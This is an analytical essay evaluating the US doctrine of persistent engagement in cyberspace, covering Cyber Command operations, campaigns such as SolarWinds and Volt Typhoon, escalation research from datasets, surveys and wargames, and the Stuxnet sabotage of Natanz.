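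The American government never officially confirmed any of this, as Al Jazeera's *سلاح أمريكا السري الذي عطل دفاعات إيران* notes in a review of how the United States has disclosed its cyber operations. An Iranian minister said American cyberattacks had failed.

If the officials were right, this is one of the longest-lasting effects of any known American operation in the doctrine's early years. The operation may have prevented some covert attacks on shipping, but it did not make Iran noticeably more cautious. In July Iranian forces openly seized a British-flagged tanker, and in September drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities, an attack that Washington also attributed to Iran. The officials disagreed about whether the operation had been worth the intelligence they lost by using their access.

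The better argument for the operation is that it replaced an air strike. It gave Trump a way to respond without killing anyone, and Iran did not answer with a larger attack on American forces. Healey and Jervis think hacking can relieve pressure in this way when neither side wants a war.

### TrickBot and REvil

TrickBot was a botnet of at least a million computers, whose Russian-speaking operators helped ransomware gangs get into their victims' networks. Before the November 2020 election, American officials worried that a ransomware gang might lock voter rolls or the systems that report results. In late September and again at the start of October, Cyber Command cut large numbers of the infected computers off from their operators, according to four officials cited by The Washington Post. The officials did not expect this to destroy the botnet permanently.

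Microsoft took separate action against the same botnet that month, under a court order. By 20 October it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified, or 94%. Because the two efforts overlapped, it is very hard to tell how much of the damage Cyber Command caused.

TrickBot's operators recovered quickly. On 28 October the FBI and other agencies warned American hospitals of an imminent wave of ransomware from criminals who used TrickBot, and in February 2021 the security company Check Point ranked TrickBot as the most common malware it was seeing. The gang abandoned it about a year later. The operation may have succeeded in protecting one election for a few weeks, since no ransomware attack seriously disrupted the vote, but there is no public evidence that anyone had been planning such an attack.

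Cyber Command did better against REvil, a ransomware gang that had attacked the meat processor JBS and the software company Kaseya. According to the Washington Post, the command made the gang's website unreachable in October 2021, after a foreign partner had hacked the gang's servers. One of the gang's leaders discovered the intrusion, announced on a criminal forum that somebody was looking for him, and quit. Russian authorities arrested several alleged members in January 2022.

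The leader seems to have quit because he thought he might be found, not because rebuilding a website would take time. That looks more like fear of punishment than denial. It also depended on his noticing the intruders, so it would not have worked if they had stayed hidden. Other gangs continued ransomware attacks without REvil, which is roughly what one would expect from Nye's comparison with crime.

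### Hunt forward missions

Hunt forward missions are the best-documented part of persistent engagement because the host government knows about them and often acknowledges them publicly. *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) reports more than a hundred deployments to over 30 countries "in recent years", including more than two dozen missions in 2025. Rudd's predecessor, General Timothy Haugh, reported 22 missions in 2023, so the pace has not risen much.

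Cyber Command often publishes the malicious code its teams bring back from abroad so that security companies can recognise it. Rudd says this makes internet users safer and frustrates authoritarian governments' operations. The first claim is plausible, but the second depends on how long attackers take to replace a published tool, and Rudd gives no figures for that.

Ukraine is the most persuasive case. An American team arrived in December 2021 and left shortly before the Russian invasion. The Financial Times reported in March 2022 that Americans had found and removed data-destroying code from the network of the Ukrainian railways, which then carried nearly a million people to safety in the first ten days of the war. Similar code went unnoticed at the border police, and computers at a crossing into Romania stopped working as refugees tried to leave.

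That is about as close as the public record comes to comparing a network the Americans had cleaned with one they had not. But it is only one pair of networks, and the Ukrainians and several private companies were defending them too. The mission did not change what Russia wanted to do, but it kept one Russian operation from working, which is enough to count as success under cyber persistence theory.

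Other partners got less lasting relief. After Iranian hackers disrupted Albanian government services in July 2022, an American team spent several months in the country. Iranian-linked hackers still hit Albania's parliament and a telephone company at the end of 2023. Montenegro, which Nakasone and Sulmeyer had used as their opening example, lost many of its government services to a ransomware attack in August 2022. A mission of a few weeks or months can't maintain a network for years after cleaning it.

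### SolarWinds, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Three large campaigns against the United States got through while the doctrine was in force.

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a company whose software many organisations use to manage their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers then exploited around 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign that December while investigating a theft from its own network. The Biden administration responded in April 2021 by imposing sanctions and expelling ten diplomats. The same hackers later broke into Microsoft's corporate email.

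The Chinese group Volt Typhoon has footholds in American power, water and transport networks. In February 2024, American agencies reported that it had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The FBI had just removed the group's code from hundreds of privately owned American routers that the group used to disguise its activity, but researchers saw it rebuilding this network of routers before the end of 2024.

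Salt Typhoon, also Chinese, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies by the end of 2024, according to the White House, and collected call records and some private conversations. The Treasury sanctioned one Chinese company over the breaches in January 2025. *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, by Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the Trump administration then paused further sanctions it had planned, to avoid disturbing trade negotiations. Ferren doubts that an offence-first approach will do much to reduce the threat from a state as capable as China.

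Critics say these campaigns refute persistent engagement, while supporters reply that the campaigns illustrate its premise that intrusions are to be expected. The reply has some merit, but a new intrusion does not count in favor of a theory that already predicts intrusions. It is more useful to ask which of the doctrine's promised results the three campaigns provide evidence about.

One of those promises was early warning from work in foreign networks, which failed in the case of SolarWinds. The New York Times reported in January 2021 that sensors the command and the NSA had placed in foreign networks gave no warning, and a private company found the intruders in US networks. The record against Volt Typhoon is arguably worse. By February 2024, some of the group's footholds were five years old. They dated from early 2019, only months after the Pentagon adopted defend forward, and so had survived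 for almost the whole life of the strategy.

There is a reasonable excuse for missing these intrusions. The SolarWinds hackers worked partly through servers in the United States, where the NSA may not spy freely, and Volt Typhoon hid behind American routers. Rudd acknowledges that foreign hackers often operate through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge. A force that meets its adversaries abroad will tend to miss those already operating through networks at home. But this is a reason to spend more on the FBI, CISA and the owners of the networks, and it is hard to see how running more operations overseas would fix the problem.

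The campaigns are weaker evidence of whether operations abroad make a rival's hacking harder. China might have got into twice as many power companies if Cyber Command had done nothing. SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon are also poor tests of deterrence, because they were mostly espionage, which few people expected deterrence to prevent. Volt Typhoon is a better test, since the US government does want China to stop preparing to sabotage American infrastructure. Both persistent engagement and deterrence have a poor record against Volt Typhoon so far. Officials have publicly accused China, disrupted its tools and warned of consequences, but China has stayed in the networks.

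To show that the doctrine was working, a government could publish how long intruders remain in important networks before being detected. If that time fell from years to weeks, it would be reasonable to give defend forward some of the credit, along with better defences at home.

### Eight thousand missions

The Pentagon prefers to publish the number of missions. Rudd told the Senate committee on 28 April 2026 that Cyber Command had executed "more than 8,000 cyber missions" in 2025, 25% more than in 2024, and that he expected the number to rise again in 2026. He had given the House the same figures a week earlier, and elaborated on them at neither hearing, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026).

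The figures imply about 6,400 missions in 2024 and 22 a day in 2025, but they don't show what counts as a mission. Cyber Command defends the military's own networks, supports other commands and works against foreign hackers, and Rudd did not divide the total among these tasks. Hunt forward missions, the activity outsiders know most about, would make up around 0.3% of the 8,000 if each counted as one mission.

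Even a precise count of missions would measure effort rather than results. The number could go up because operations succeed and commanders ask for more, because rivals keep recovering and the command has to disrupt them again, or because the United States is fighting more wars, as it was in 2026.

The Senate Armed Services Committee heard more about the strain on cyber forces than about the results of their operations. Its chairman, Roger Wicker, said cyber operators were working overtime and the military was not ready to produce replacements. Senator Jack Reed worried about how many skilled people were leaving for private companies. In his written statement, Rudd reported that his forces met their readiness standards but were "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment".

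### Venezuela and Iran, 2025 and 2026

Since the summer of 2025, the best-known American cyber operations have supported attacks by aircraft and special forces. Their effects are difficult to separate from those of the attacks because both hit the same enemy on the same night. Otherwise, their success should be easier to judge, since they have a clear purpose and end quickly.

The first of them accompanied the bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that month that Cyber Command had supported the strikes, but the details remained secret for eight months. The Record then reported that a cyber operation had helped keep Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at the American aircraft, according to a Russian summary, Mail.ru's *TR*. A source told The Record that the Americans had found a weak spot from which they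 could disrupt the whole system. Iran did not fire on the aircraft, but it might not have fired even without the cyber operation, because the bombers were stealthy and Israel had spent more than a week attacking Iranian air defences.

Cyber Command's part in the January 2026 raid on Caracas is less clear. The Record's report credits it with cutting off electricity and disabling air-defence radars and hand-held radios. Caine said only that Cyber Command and Space Command had produced effects in support of the raid, and Rudd praised his people for integrating "cyber effects and intelligence" without naming an effect. Experts told CyberScoop that physical attacks could explain the outages, but they did not rule out a cyberattack. Venezuela was also an easy target. *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that the country had an already decaying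 energy system and little cyber capability of its own.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran. According to in.gr's *Πώς οι ΗΠΑ έχουν εντάξει ενεργά τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις στις πολεμικές τους επιχειρήσεις* (2026), which draws on Foreign Policy, General Caine said that American cyber and space operators had started to disrupt Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond before the first bombs fell. He also claimed that they had kept disrupting communications and sensors through the first 57 hours, according to RUSI. Both claims come from a general assessing his own side's performance three days into the war.

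Some of the visible signs are also ambiguous. Cyberattacks knocked several Iranian news agencies offline on the first morning, and NetBlocks, a monitoring group cited by Al Jazeera, found that Iran's internet traffic had fallen to 4% of its normal level. But Iran's government has shut down the internet in past crises, so the drop in traffic may have little to do with American hackers.

The operations that most impressed analysts gathered intelligence. The Soufan Center (2026) judged that the most influential cyber operation of the war was probably Israel's access to Tehran's traffic cameras, which let it track Revolutionary Guards personnel. Someone also hijacked a popular Iranian prayer app to send messages urging soldiers to lay down their weapons. A Lawfare commentary treated this as trivial by comparison, and suggested that the intruders had originally wanted the app for its users' location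 data. If so, they gave up a good source of intelligence to send the messages, although by then the war had begun and they may have had less use for it. These cases fit Rovner's view that hacking is mainly an intelligence contest. RUSI similarly regards cyber capabilities as critical for reconnaissance, but not decisive by themselves.

Iran's hackers did not stop. In March Uren (2026), in *Successful War Leaves Iran With One Option, Cyber*, found little retaliation from them beyond one destructive attack on a target in Michigan, but he expected the war to increase Iran's appetite for such attacks in the long run. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* likewise predicted a new phase of cyber escalation. The Soufan Center thought strikes on Iran's leadership had weakened some of its most sophisticated hacking, while proxies and volunteers continued a significant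 campaign. So where Iranian hacking did decline, the bombing may explain more of the decline than Cyber Command's operations against Iranian networks. By June the United States and Iran had a preliminary peace deal, but DiMolfetta (2026), in *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say*, reported that American officials still expected the hacking to go on.

Erica Lonergan told The Record that cyber capabilities were becoming a routine part of military operations, but warned against drawing broad conclusions from the operations in Iran and Venezuela about a confrontation with China. China has far better defenders than either country, and a war over Taiwan might last much longer than a raid.

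### How long access lasts in a war

Duration matters because cyber operations tend to use up the access they depend on. RUSI sees a pattern in Ukraine and Venezuela in which cyber effects matter most at the start of a campaign. Bombing a command centre also destroys any access intruders had to its systems. Operators then have to find new ways in while the enemy is on alert and changing its systems.

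American officials have begun to complain about shortages. In September, Sutton said demand was outrunning supply and called building more capabilities her single priority, Otto reports. The shortage could exist because the force used up much of its access in Iran, or because it has too few operators or too many requests. Sutton gave no figures that would show which explanation is correct.

Money might not fix the problem quickly, because general-purpose tools save time only once attackers have a way in. Cyber Command officials told The Record that they had developed a group of tools over six months for use in "any operation" anywhere in the world. But according to Mail.ru's summary of the same report, a second source said that this kind of operation is extremely difficult against America's main adversaries because the attackers first have to find a weak point.

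This also affects persistent engagement in peacetime. Ferren thinks that supporting wars should be Cyber Command's top priority, but that doing so may leave fewer people to disrupt the hackers who threaten American infrastructure. Any foothold the command uses against those hackers today may be gone when a war starts, so saving one for a war means not using it now. Fischerkeller and Harknett argued that competition below armed conflict rewards constant action over holding targets at risk. Cyber Command may find that advice harder to follow after a year in which its most celebrated operations all depended on access it had prepared and held back.

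### Secrecy and the missing counterfactual

The public record of these operations is also a biased sample, because officials are more likely to disclose a success than a failure. Suppose that Cyber Command conducted 100 important operations and 20 of them worked. If officials disclosed 10 of the successes and 4 of the failures, the operations would appear to work 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. These numbers are invented, but even a modest preference for disclosing successes would distort a list as short as the one above.

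The public record can also understate what the operations achieved, because the most valuable ones may stay secret while the access still works and the enemy hasn't noticed. If an operation quietly foiled a Russian intrusion in 2022, the only public sign would be that no attack occurred.

US officials have also become more open about cyber operations. Al Jazeera contrasts the leaks of 2019 and the eight-month silence of 2025 with the weeks before the 2026 war, when the administration advertised its capabilities. Lauryn Williams, a former White House cyber official quoted by in.gr, regarded open boasting about such operations as new. The administration may hope to deter other countries by showing what it can do, although China can't learn from a general description whether the United States can get into Chinese networks. American cyber power may look more effective in 2026 than in 2019 partly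 because officials talk about it more.

Even with better disclosure, nobody could know how the 2018 midterms would have gone if the Internet Research Agency had stayed online. Cyber Command also chooses when to act, usually when it expects trouble. If the trouble doesn't come, the operation may have prevented it or the forecast may have been wrong. Even when trouble does come, the operation may have made it less severe rather than failed. It is just as easy to blame an operation for a rise in attacks that was actually caused by the crisis that led Washington to order it.

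A long pause in US operations against one country could help show what they achieve, if researchers could compare that country's hacking before, during and after the pause. The Record reported in February 2025 that Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered Cyber Command to stop planning against Russia, including planning for offensive operations. The Pentagon denied that he had cancelled or delayed any operations, and Representative Don Bacon later said there had been a one-day pause.

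## Incident datasets, survey experiments and wargames

Researchers can rarely observe what happens when governments stop their cyber operations, so they have had to find other ways to compare a world with these operations to one without them. Some look for patterns in datasets of hundreds of incidents. Others run survey experiments, which ask people how they would respond to a hypothetical attack, or wargames, which put people in charge of a hypothetical crisis.

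Most of this work is about whether cyber operations make a rival give in and whether they lead to escalation. Persistent engagement depends heavily on the answer to the second question, because operating every day would be reckless if each operation carried much risk of war. A commentary in Lawfare describes Fischerkeller and Harknett's assumption that the risk of escalation is limited as the linchpin of their alternative to deterrence.

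### Counting concessions and retaliation

The best-known count of cyber incidents is the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID), which covers pairs of rival states ("dyads"). Its coders look for operations against one state that public sources attribute to another. They exclude ordinary crime and can count many separate attacks as one incident if the attacks were part of the same operation.

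The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* reports that version 2.0 of the dataset has 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Espionage makes up 61% of them and simple disruption 28%. Degradation, the dataset's term for damaging or destroying systems, makes up 10.7%. Only 2.8% of the incidents led to a concession.

The previous version had 266 incidents and a concession rate of 4.5%. Both rates work out to about 12 concessions, so the 167 added incidents include almost no new concessions.

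The rate is low partly because most hackers, such as spies copying files, aren't asking for anything. But even if all 12 or so concessions had come from disruption and degradation, those operations would have succeeded only about 7% of the time. *Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, Jensen and Maness, 2018) likewise found that disruption, espionage and degradation all usually fail to win political concessions.

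In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, Valeriano and Jensen reported that only 11 of 272 cyber operations between 2000 and 2016 produced even a temporary concession. In each of those 11 cases the attacker also used other means, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats, so the concessions can't be credited to hacking alone.

They also found that victims retaliated in cyberspace within a year after 89 of the 272 operations, about a third. Of those responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website. Most of the other 35 were American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese hacking, leaving only ten other stronger responses in 17 years. Victims seldom responded more severely than the original attack.

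Valeriano and Jensen use these figures to argue against persistent engagement. They question whether more attacks would help if attacks neither compel nor deter rivals. They also fear that a more aggressive United States could cause the escalation that has so far not occurred.

The theorists have a good answer to the first point, since a cyber fait accompli doesn't require a concession. The low rate of concessions is a bigger problem for Cyber Command, which said in 2018 that its operations would also influence adversaries' calculations. Still, the data offer it some encouragement, since most of the 11 concessions followed long American counterespionage campaigns, usually against China or Russia. Valeriano and Jensen call the American approach in those years active defence and distinguish it from the preemption they saw in the 2018 Command Vision. The two do differ, but operators who wait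 inside an adversary's network and then strike are closer to defending forward than to holding forces in reserve.

The researchers can only count what becomes public, so their conclusions about war are safer than those about concessions. They may have missed concessions that governments made quietly, but everyone would know if a hack had started a war.

The retaliation figure is the least reliable. It omits secret responses, and it depends on how coders decide that one operation is a response to another. Suppose a state hacked its rival at random, on average once every two and a half years. About a third of the rival's operations would then be followed within a year by one from that state, by coincidence. A coder who relied on timing alone would record the same rate of retaliation that Valeriano and Jensen report.

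Two US government organizations, Army Cyber Command and the Naval Postgraduate School, also collaborated on version 2.0 of the data. The team says it cannot remove this bias, only moderate it by being open and consistent.

In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) compared the records of cyberattacks and physical violence in the war in Ukraine to see whether the fighting changed in response to the cyberattacks. This method did not require them to judge why a government changed its mind. The fighting hardly changed, and hackers on both sides had difficulty even responding to battlefield events, much less shaping them. In Syria's civil war, they found that the timing of cyber actions was independent of the fighting.

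This is good evidence that hacking did not coerce armies in those wars. It is weaker evidence about peacetime, because soldiers in combat face more serious threats than a disabled website, and a government with less at stake might concede more easily.

The data also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Russia used much more destructive code. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment concluded that Russian cyberattacks may have contributed modestly to the initial assault by adding to the chaos and possibly by disrupting satellite communications at the front. He thought they did negligible damage after that.

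### Measuring persistent engagement

None of these studies tests persistent engagement itself, and DCID covers only about the first two years after Cyber Command adopted the doctrine. In *Rough and Ready*, Healey and Jenkins (2019) suggested how the government could test it. They saw no evidence at the time on whether more American operations would restrain adversaries or provoke them.

Their simplest test uses the five-level scale the government already uses to rate cyber incidents. Officials would count the incidents at level 3 or above each year and see whether the number fell. The count would include incidents the public never hears about, but the results might be classified for the same reason.

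Outsiders could instead count incidents comparable to the theft of personnel files from OPM, since Bolton had named that theft as an example of what the new policy should deter. Healey and Jenkins argued that anything less than a sharp fall in such incidents would count heavily against the doctrine, because its supporters had presented it as perhaps the most important defensive step the country had ever taken.

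But large thefts are rare, so the yearly count will vary widely by chance. If the United States suffered an average of three a year and nothing changed, about one year in five would still have one or none. Researchers would need several years of data to distinguish a real improvement from luck.

Investigators also discover many intrusions late. A count made in 2020 would have omitted the footholds that Volt Typhoon already had, so its total for 2019 would have been too low.

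The third test follows one adversary with one goal, such as China's theft of commercial secrets after the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi. It takes more work than the others, but it can provide evidence about a particular policy. Healey and Jenkins also suggest comparing adversaries with one another, because a technical change such as better software should affect all of them. Suppose that Russia's successful intrusions fell by 30% after a year of American operations against its hackers, while those of another country Cyber Command had left alone fell by 20%. The operations could then account for about 10 percentage points of Russia's decline, provided that nothing else had affected the two countries differently.

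That proviso matters because Washington tends to sanction, indict and disrupt the same people. Better defences are a further complication, and Healey later argued that the government needs metrics to separate the effects of deterrence from those of a more defensible internet. He thinks this should be possible because states attack one another so often that deterrence can be measured by degree, whereas nuclear deterrence can be observed only when it fails.

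According to an article in Lawfare, incidents would still happen in a more defensible world, but attackers would usually fail to reach their goals and the damage would seldom spread. Deterrence would instead reduce the number of attempts, so its effects should be fairly easy to distinguish from those of better defences. The effects of persistent engagement are much harder to distinguish from those of better defences because, according to its theorists, it also works by making attempts fail. A graph of national losses would therefore look the same whether Cyber Command's operations or software patches had made the attempts fail.

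Healey and Caudill (2020), in *Success of Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace*, called for researchers to track whether the strategy was stabilising cyberspace or provoking more attacks. They did not propose a measure of their own, but they did list five things the strategy would need:

- leaders who understand it and stay with it for years
- a trained and equipped force
- clear signals to adversaries
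- the trust of allies and technology companies
- good coordination across the government

They thought the United States might have the first two. The list is sensible, but it gives supporters another way to explain away a disappointing result, by blaming a missing condition. It would be better to decide beforehand which conditions are essential and measure those too.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind that covers the doctrine's eight years. Healey and Snyder offered an informed judgment but no count when they wrote in September 2026 that adversaries were not obviously doing less. Newer datasets would make a count easier. EuRepoC, a European repository of cyber incidents since 2000, has a version arranged by pairs of states. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (2026) describes a collection that relies partly on software to search news sites, the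 dark web and a global news-monitoring project. Automated searches will find more incidents, but an apparent rise in attacks may only reflect more news coverage.

### Surveys of public opinion

Incident data can't show what would happen if a hacker did as much damage as a bomb, because hackers so far have done much less. In a survey experiment, researchers can invent such an attack, give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of the story, and compare their answers.

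A 2020 Hoover Institution briefing frames the question as a dispute over whether people care about an attack's effects or its means. If they care about effects, they should want the same retaliation for a blackout whether a hacker or a missile caused it, but if they care about means, they may tolerate harm from a hacker that they would not tolerate from a missile.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this on Americans in 2019. Valeriano and Jensen's *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* (2022) reports that respondents were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack than after an attack by other means, even when they thought the attacks were comparable in magnitude.

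The result suggests a lower risk of escalation, but it also suggests weaker deterrence, because a threat of military retaliation is less credible if the public is reluctant to support it. The result also complicates the theory of agreed competition, which sets its upper limit at effects equivalent to an armed attack. States that react to the means of an attack rather than its effects might let a hacker go well past that limit before they used force.

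Valeriano and Jensen ran a larger survey, which they describe in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation* (2019). The polling company YouGov questioned about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel between December 2018 and January 2019, which gave 2,993 usable responses. Respondents read about a crisis between Green and Purple, two imaginary nuclear-armed rivals with a territorial dispute. The survey split them into four groups, according to whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether they could choose cyber responses.

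Only 9.9% of American, 15.8% of Russian and 5.5% of Israeli participants wanted to escalate. Jensen and Valeriano found that, outside Russia, neither starting the crisis with a cyber incident nor making cyber responses available seemed to have much effect on this. They concluded that the results cast doubt on the idea that cyberspace is inherently escalatory, and that conclusion seems right for a crisis like this one.

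They also concluded that cyber operations offer an "offramp" from crises, but the survey supports this less well. Across the three countries, 688 people chose to de-escalate when they had cyber options, and about 680 did so when they had none. The researchers point to the Russians, who de-escalated more than expected when they had cyber options. But the expected figure was based on all three countries together, and Russians were more inclined to de-escalate in general. Among Russians alone, 53% de-escalated with cyber options and 49% without, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of 500.

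There is better evidence that cyber options replace displays of military strength. Among survey respondents who wanted a proportional response, 243 chose a show of force when they had no cyber options, but 158 did when they had them. Some of this drop may only reflect the longer list of choices, since the number choosing sanctions on individuals fell by about as much. Cyberattacks also took the place of a military reprisal after Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015, when a wave of them hit Turkish banks and government websites.

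Ordinary citizens' survey answers are weak evidence of how a president would respond to an attack, because a president has intelligence briefings and an election to consider. Public opinion still matters, since leaders may escalate partly because voters expect it. But it can only influence responses to attacks that the public knows about, and much of persistent engagement is secret.

### What people do in wargames

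Wargames let researchers study how people with more relevant experience handle a detailed crisis. Schneider examined games that American officials played between 2011 and 2016. According to the Atlantic Council paper's summary of her findings, the officials used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes, and they worried that these operations would raise the risk of nuclear war. They evidently did not see hacking as a safe way to respond without escalating the crisis, so Trump's decision in 2019 to hack Iran instead of launching an air strike looks less typical.

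Valeriano and Jensen turned Green and Purple into a game for 400 participants. Just over half were students in advanced politics classes, 100 were military personnel and 40 worked on foreign policy in government. They received packets modelled on briefings for the US National Security Council, recorded their initial preference and then chose three responses from a list. As in the survey, the researchers varied whether the rival seemed to be using cyber operations and whether the participant could use them. There were 100 people in each group:

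| Rival using cyber operations? | Cyber options available? | Prefer to de-escalate | Prefer a proportional response | Prefer to escalate | Chose above-average escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41 | 51 | 5 | 29 |
| Yes | No | 44 | 46 | 3 | 48 |
| No | Yes | 57 | 35 | 7 | 30 |
| No | No | 28 | 67 | 5 | 41 |

(A few participants were unsure. The last column refers to the responses they went on to select, which the researchers scored for how escalatory they were.)

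*De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* links having cyber options to a preference for de-escalation. Only 20 of the 400 participants wanted to escalate. In scenarios where the rival was not already hacking, 57 people with cyber options preferred to de-escalate, compared with 28 without them. The link disappeared in scenarios where the rival was already hacking, which are more relevant to persistent engagement because the doctrine assumes that rivals are doing so.

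The last column supports Valeriano and Jensen's argument better. When the rival was using cyber operations, 48 participants without cyber options chose an unusually escalatory response, compared with 29 who had such options. Valeriano and Jensen consider this measure less reliable than the stated preference, and it depends on the scores they gave each response, but it is based on what participants selected after studying the choices.

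When the rival in the game had not used cyber operations, participants' most common military substitution was to compromise individual soldiers' personal data, through identity theft or messages on social media, instead of making a public show of force with ships and aircraft. This plausibly carries less risk of a collision or a shot fired in error, but it might anger the target more than the researchers assumed.

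The biggest limitation is that the game ended once participants chose a response. Purple never got a turn, so the game could not produce the feedback that worries Healey. Both sides also had nuclear weapons in every version, and the paper acknowledges that the design cannot show whether this made participants cautious.

### Hacking nuclear command systems

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study of the networks through which leaders control nuclear weapons. Schneider told The Record that she generally puts players in groups of four to six and gives them roles such as head of state or finance minister, so that they argue over what to do as a cabinet would.

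The researchers wanted to know how players would act if they feared that hackers could disable their nuclear forces, and how they would act if they could disable the enemy's. One theory holds that a government that fears losing its weapons will use them first. Another holds that uncertainty makes governments more careful. A third holds that a government confident it can disable the enemy's weapons may be tempted to attack them.

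Schneider and colleagues found that uncertainty and fear about their own vulnerabilities gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Overconfidence was the greater danger, because players with a way into the enemy's systems were drawn towards more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. Vulnerable players were sometimes inclined to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it, which could lead to an accident.

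Researchers who study escalation usually ask how the victim reacts, and in the surveys victims mostly react mildly. In the nuclear wargame, however, much of the risk came from the side with the cyber advantage.

### Whether the results extend to vital targets

In all three kinds of study, cyber operations seldom coerce, and limited ones seldom escalate. The studies are less independent than they look, because Valeriano and Jensen worked on the dataset, the three-country survey and the Green and Purple game, and Schneider worked on the American survey and the nuclear game. Their similar results are still useful because the methods have different faults. A survey, for example, can't be biased by which incidents reach the newspapers.

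A survey result may not hold when people have to play out a crisis. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares a survey experiment with an experimental wargame on the effects of tailored nuclear weapons. Having such weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the wargame.

It is much less clear that any of this applies to an attack on something a state regards as vital. DCID rates severity from 1 (probing a network) to 10 (massive loss of life). Few incidents reach level 5 or 6, and none goes higher. None of the 433 incidents is known to have started a war. If they were all alike, that record would be hard to reconcile with a risk above about 0.7% per incident. But if only ten of them resembled an attack on a vital target, the absence of war after those ten would be compatible with a risk of 25% each.

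The attackers also chose those 433 operations, and they may have avoided any that looked likely to start a war. If so, the record shows that governments are good at judging what they can get away with, which doesn't mean they could safely go further. Healey and Caudill similarly think persistent engagement may work only when a state uses it sparingly during relative peace. The same operations might draw a harsher response if carried out on a larger scale or in a crisis.

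Kreps and Schneider's survey is the best reason to think that restraint would extend to serious attacks, since it compared attacks that people thought were about equally bad. But Kreps and Schneider asked what the public would support after an attack had already happened. A government whose nuclear command system or main weapons programme was under attack would have to consider what it was about to lose and whether it could respond later.

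The details of the target may matter as much as its importance. Schneider (2026) argues that running nuclear forces through a few central nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while networks that are complex or entangled with other systems carry more risk of unintended escalation. The argument is theoretical, and there are no cases to test it against. It does suggest that an average over hundreds of past incidents is a poor guide to the escalation risk of attacking any particular system. An attacker would need to know how the target's network is built, what else runs on it and what its owner would do if it failed, and would probably have to guess the last.

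## Cyber sabotage of nuclear and missile programmes

The United States and its allies have sabotaged a few programmes that rivals clearly considered vital, including Iran's uranium enrichment and, reportedly, North Korea's missiles. These operations aimed to keep a rival from building a new capability, whereas operations against hackers and botnets disrupt capabilities the rival already uses. A state that only wants to delay a programme doesn't need to demand anything of the target, but its sabotage must cause delays faster than the target can recover from them.

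### Why the United States sabotaged Natanz

Aanonsen (2025) retells how Stuxnet began in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*. Israel was pressing to bomb Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. President George W. Bush could support an air strike, which was politically untenable after Iraq, or continue with diplomacy, which might not satisfy Israel. He told his staff he needed a third option, and US Strategic Command proposed a cyber operation.

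The operation was meant to confuse Iran's engineers as well as break their machines. The journalist David Sanger, who interviewed officials involved, said in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that the Iranians fired people and took working centrifuges offline while they looked for the fault. One official told him, "It was to make them feel stupid." Secrecy therefore helped the sabotage work, besides protecting the people behind it.

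Iran knew roughly what Washington wanted, because the UN Security Council had demanded since 2006 that it suspend enrichment. But nobody told Iran that suspending enrichment would end the attacks, and nobody could have without admitting to the sabotage. If the operation was meant to persuade anyone, it was Israel, which American officials hoped to keep from launching an air strike.

### How much time Stuxnet bought

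The best evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used these counts in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* to conclude that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692 installed. They thought Stuxnet was a likely cause but could not rule out bad manufacturing. Iran also disconnected 11 groups of centrifuges, containing 1,804 machines in all, or about a fifth of the plant.

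These centrifuges often broke even without sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA put normal failures at up to 10% a year, or about 870 machines, so Stuxnet may have done about as much damage as an extra year of wear. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, though it stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce.

Estimates of the delay range from nothing to several years:

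- Sanger's official sources said 18 months to two years. The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, a reprint of his 2012 report, notes that some experts inside and outside the government doubted this.
- Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University, in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), put it at less than three months.
- Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive".
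- The political scientist Jon Lindsay, who wrote *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), allowed for a temporary slowdown in the rate of enrichment at best, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*.

Much of this disagreement comes from different baselines. Barzashka compares the plant with its own past, while the officials compare it with what they had expected Iran to achieve. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she found that the plant's performance improved every year, including the years of the attack, although she grants that it might have improved faster without Stuxnet. Both could be right, because a programme can grow every year and still be two years behind a forecast.

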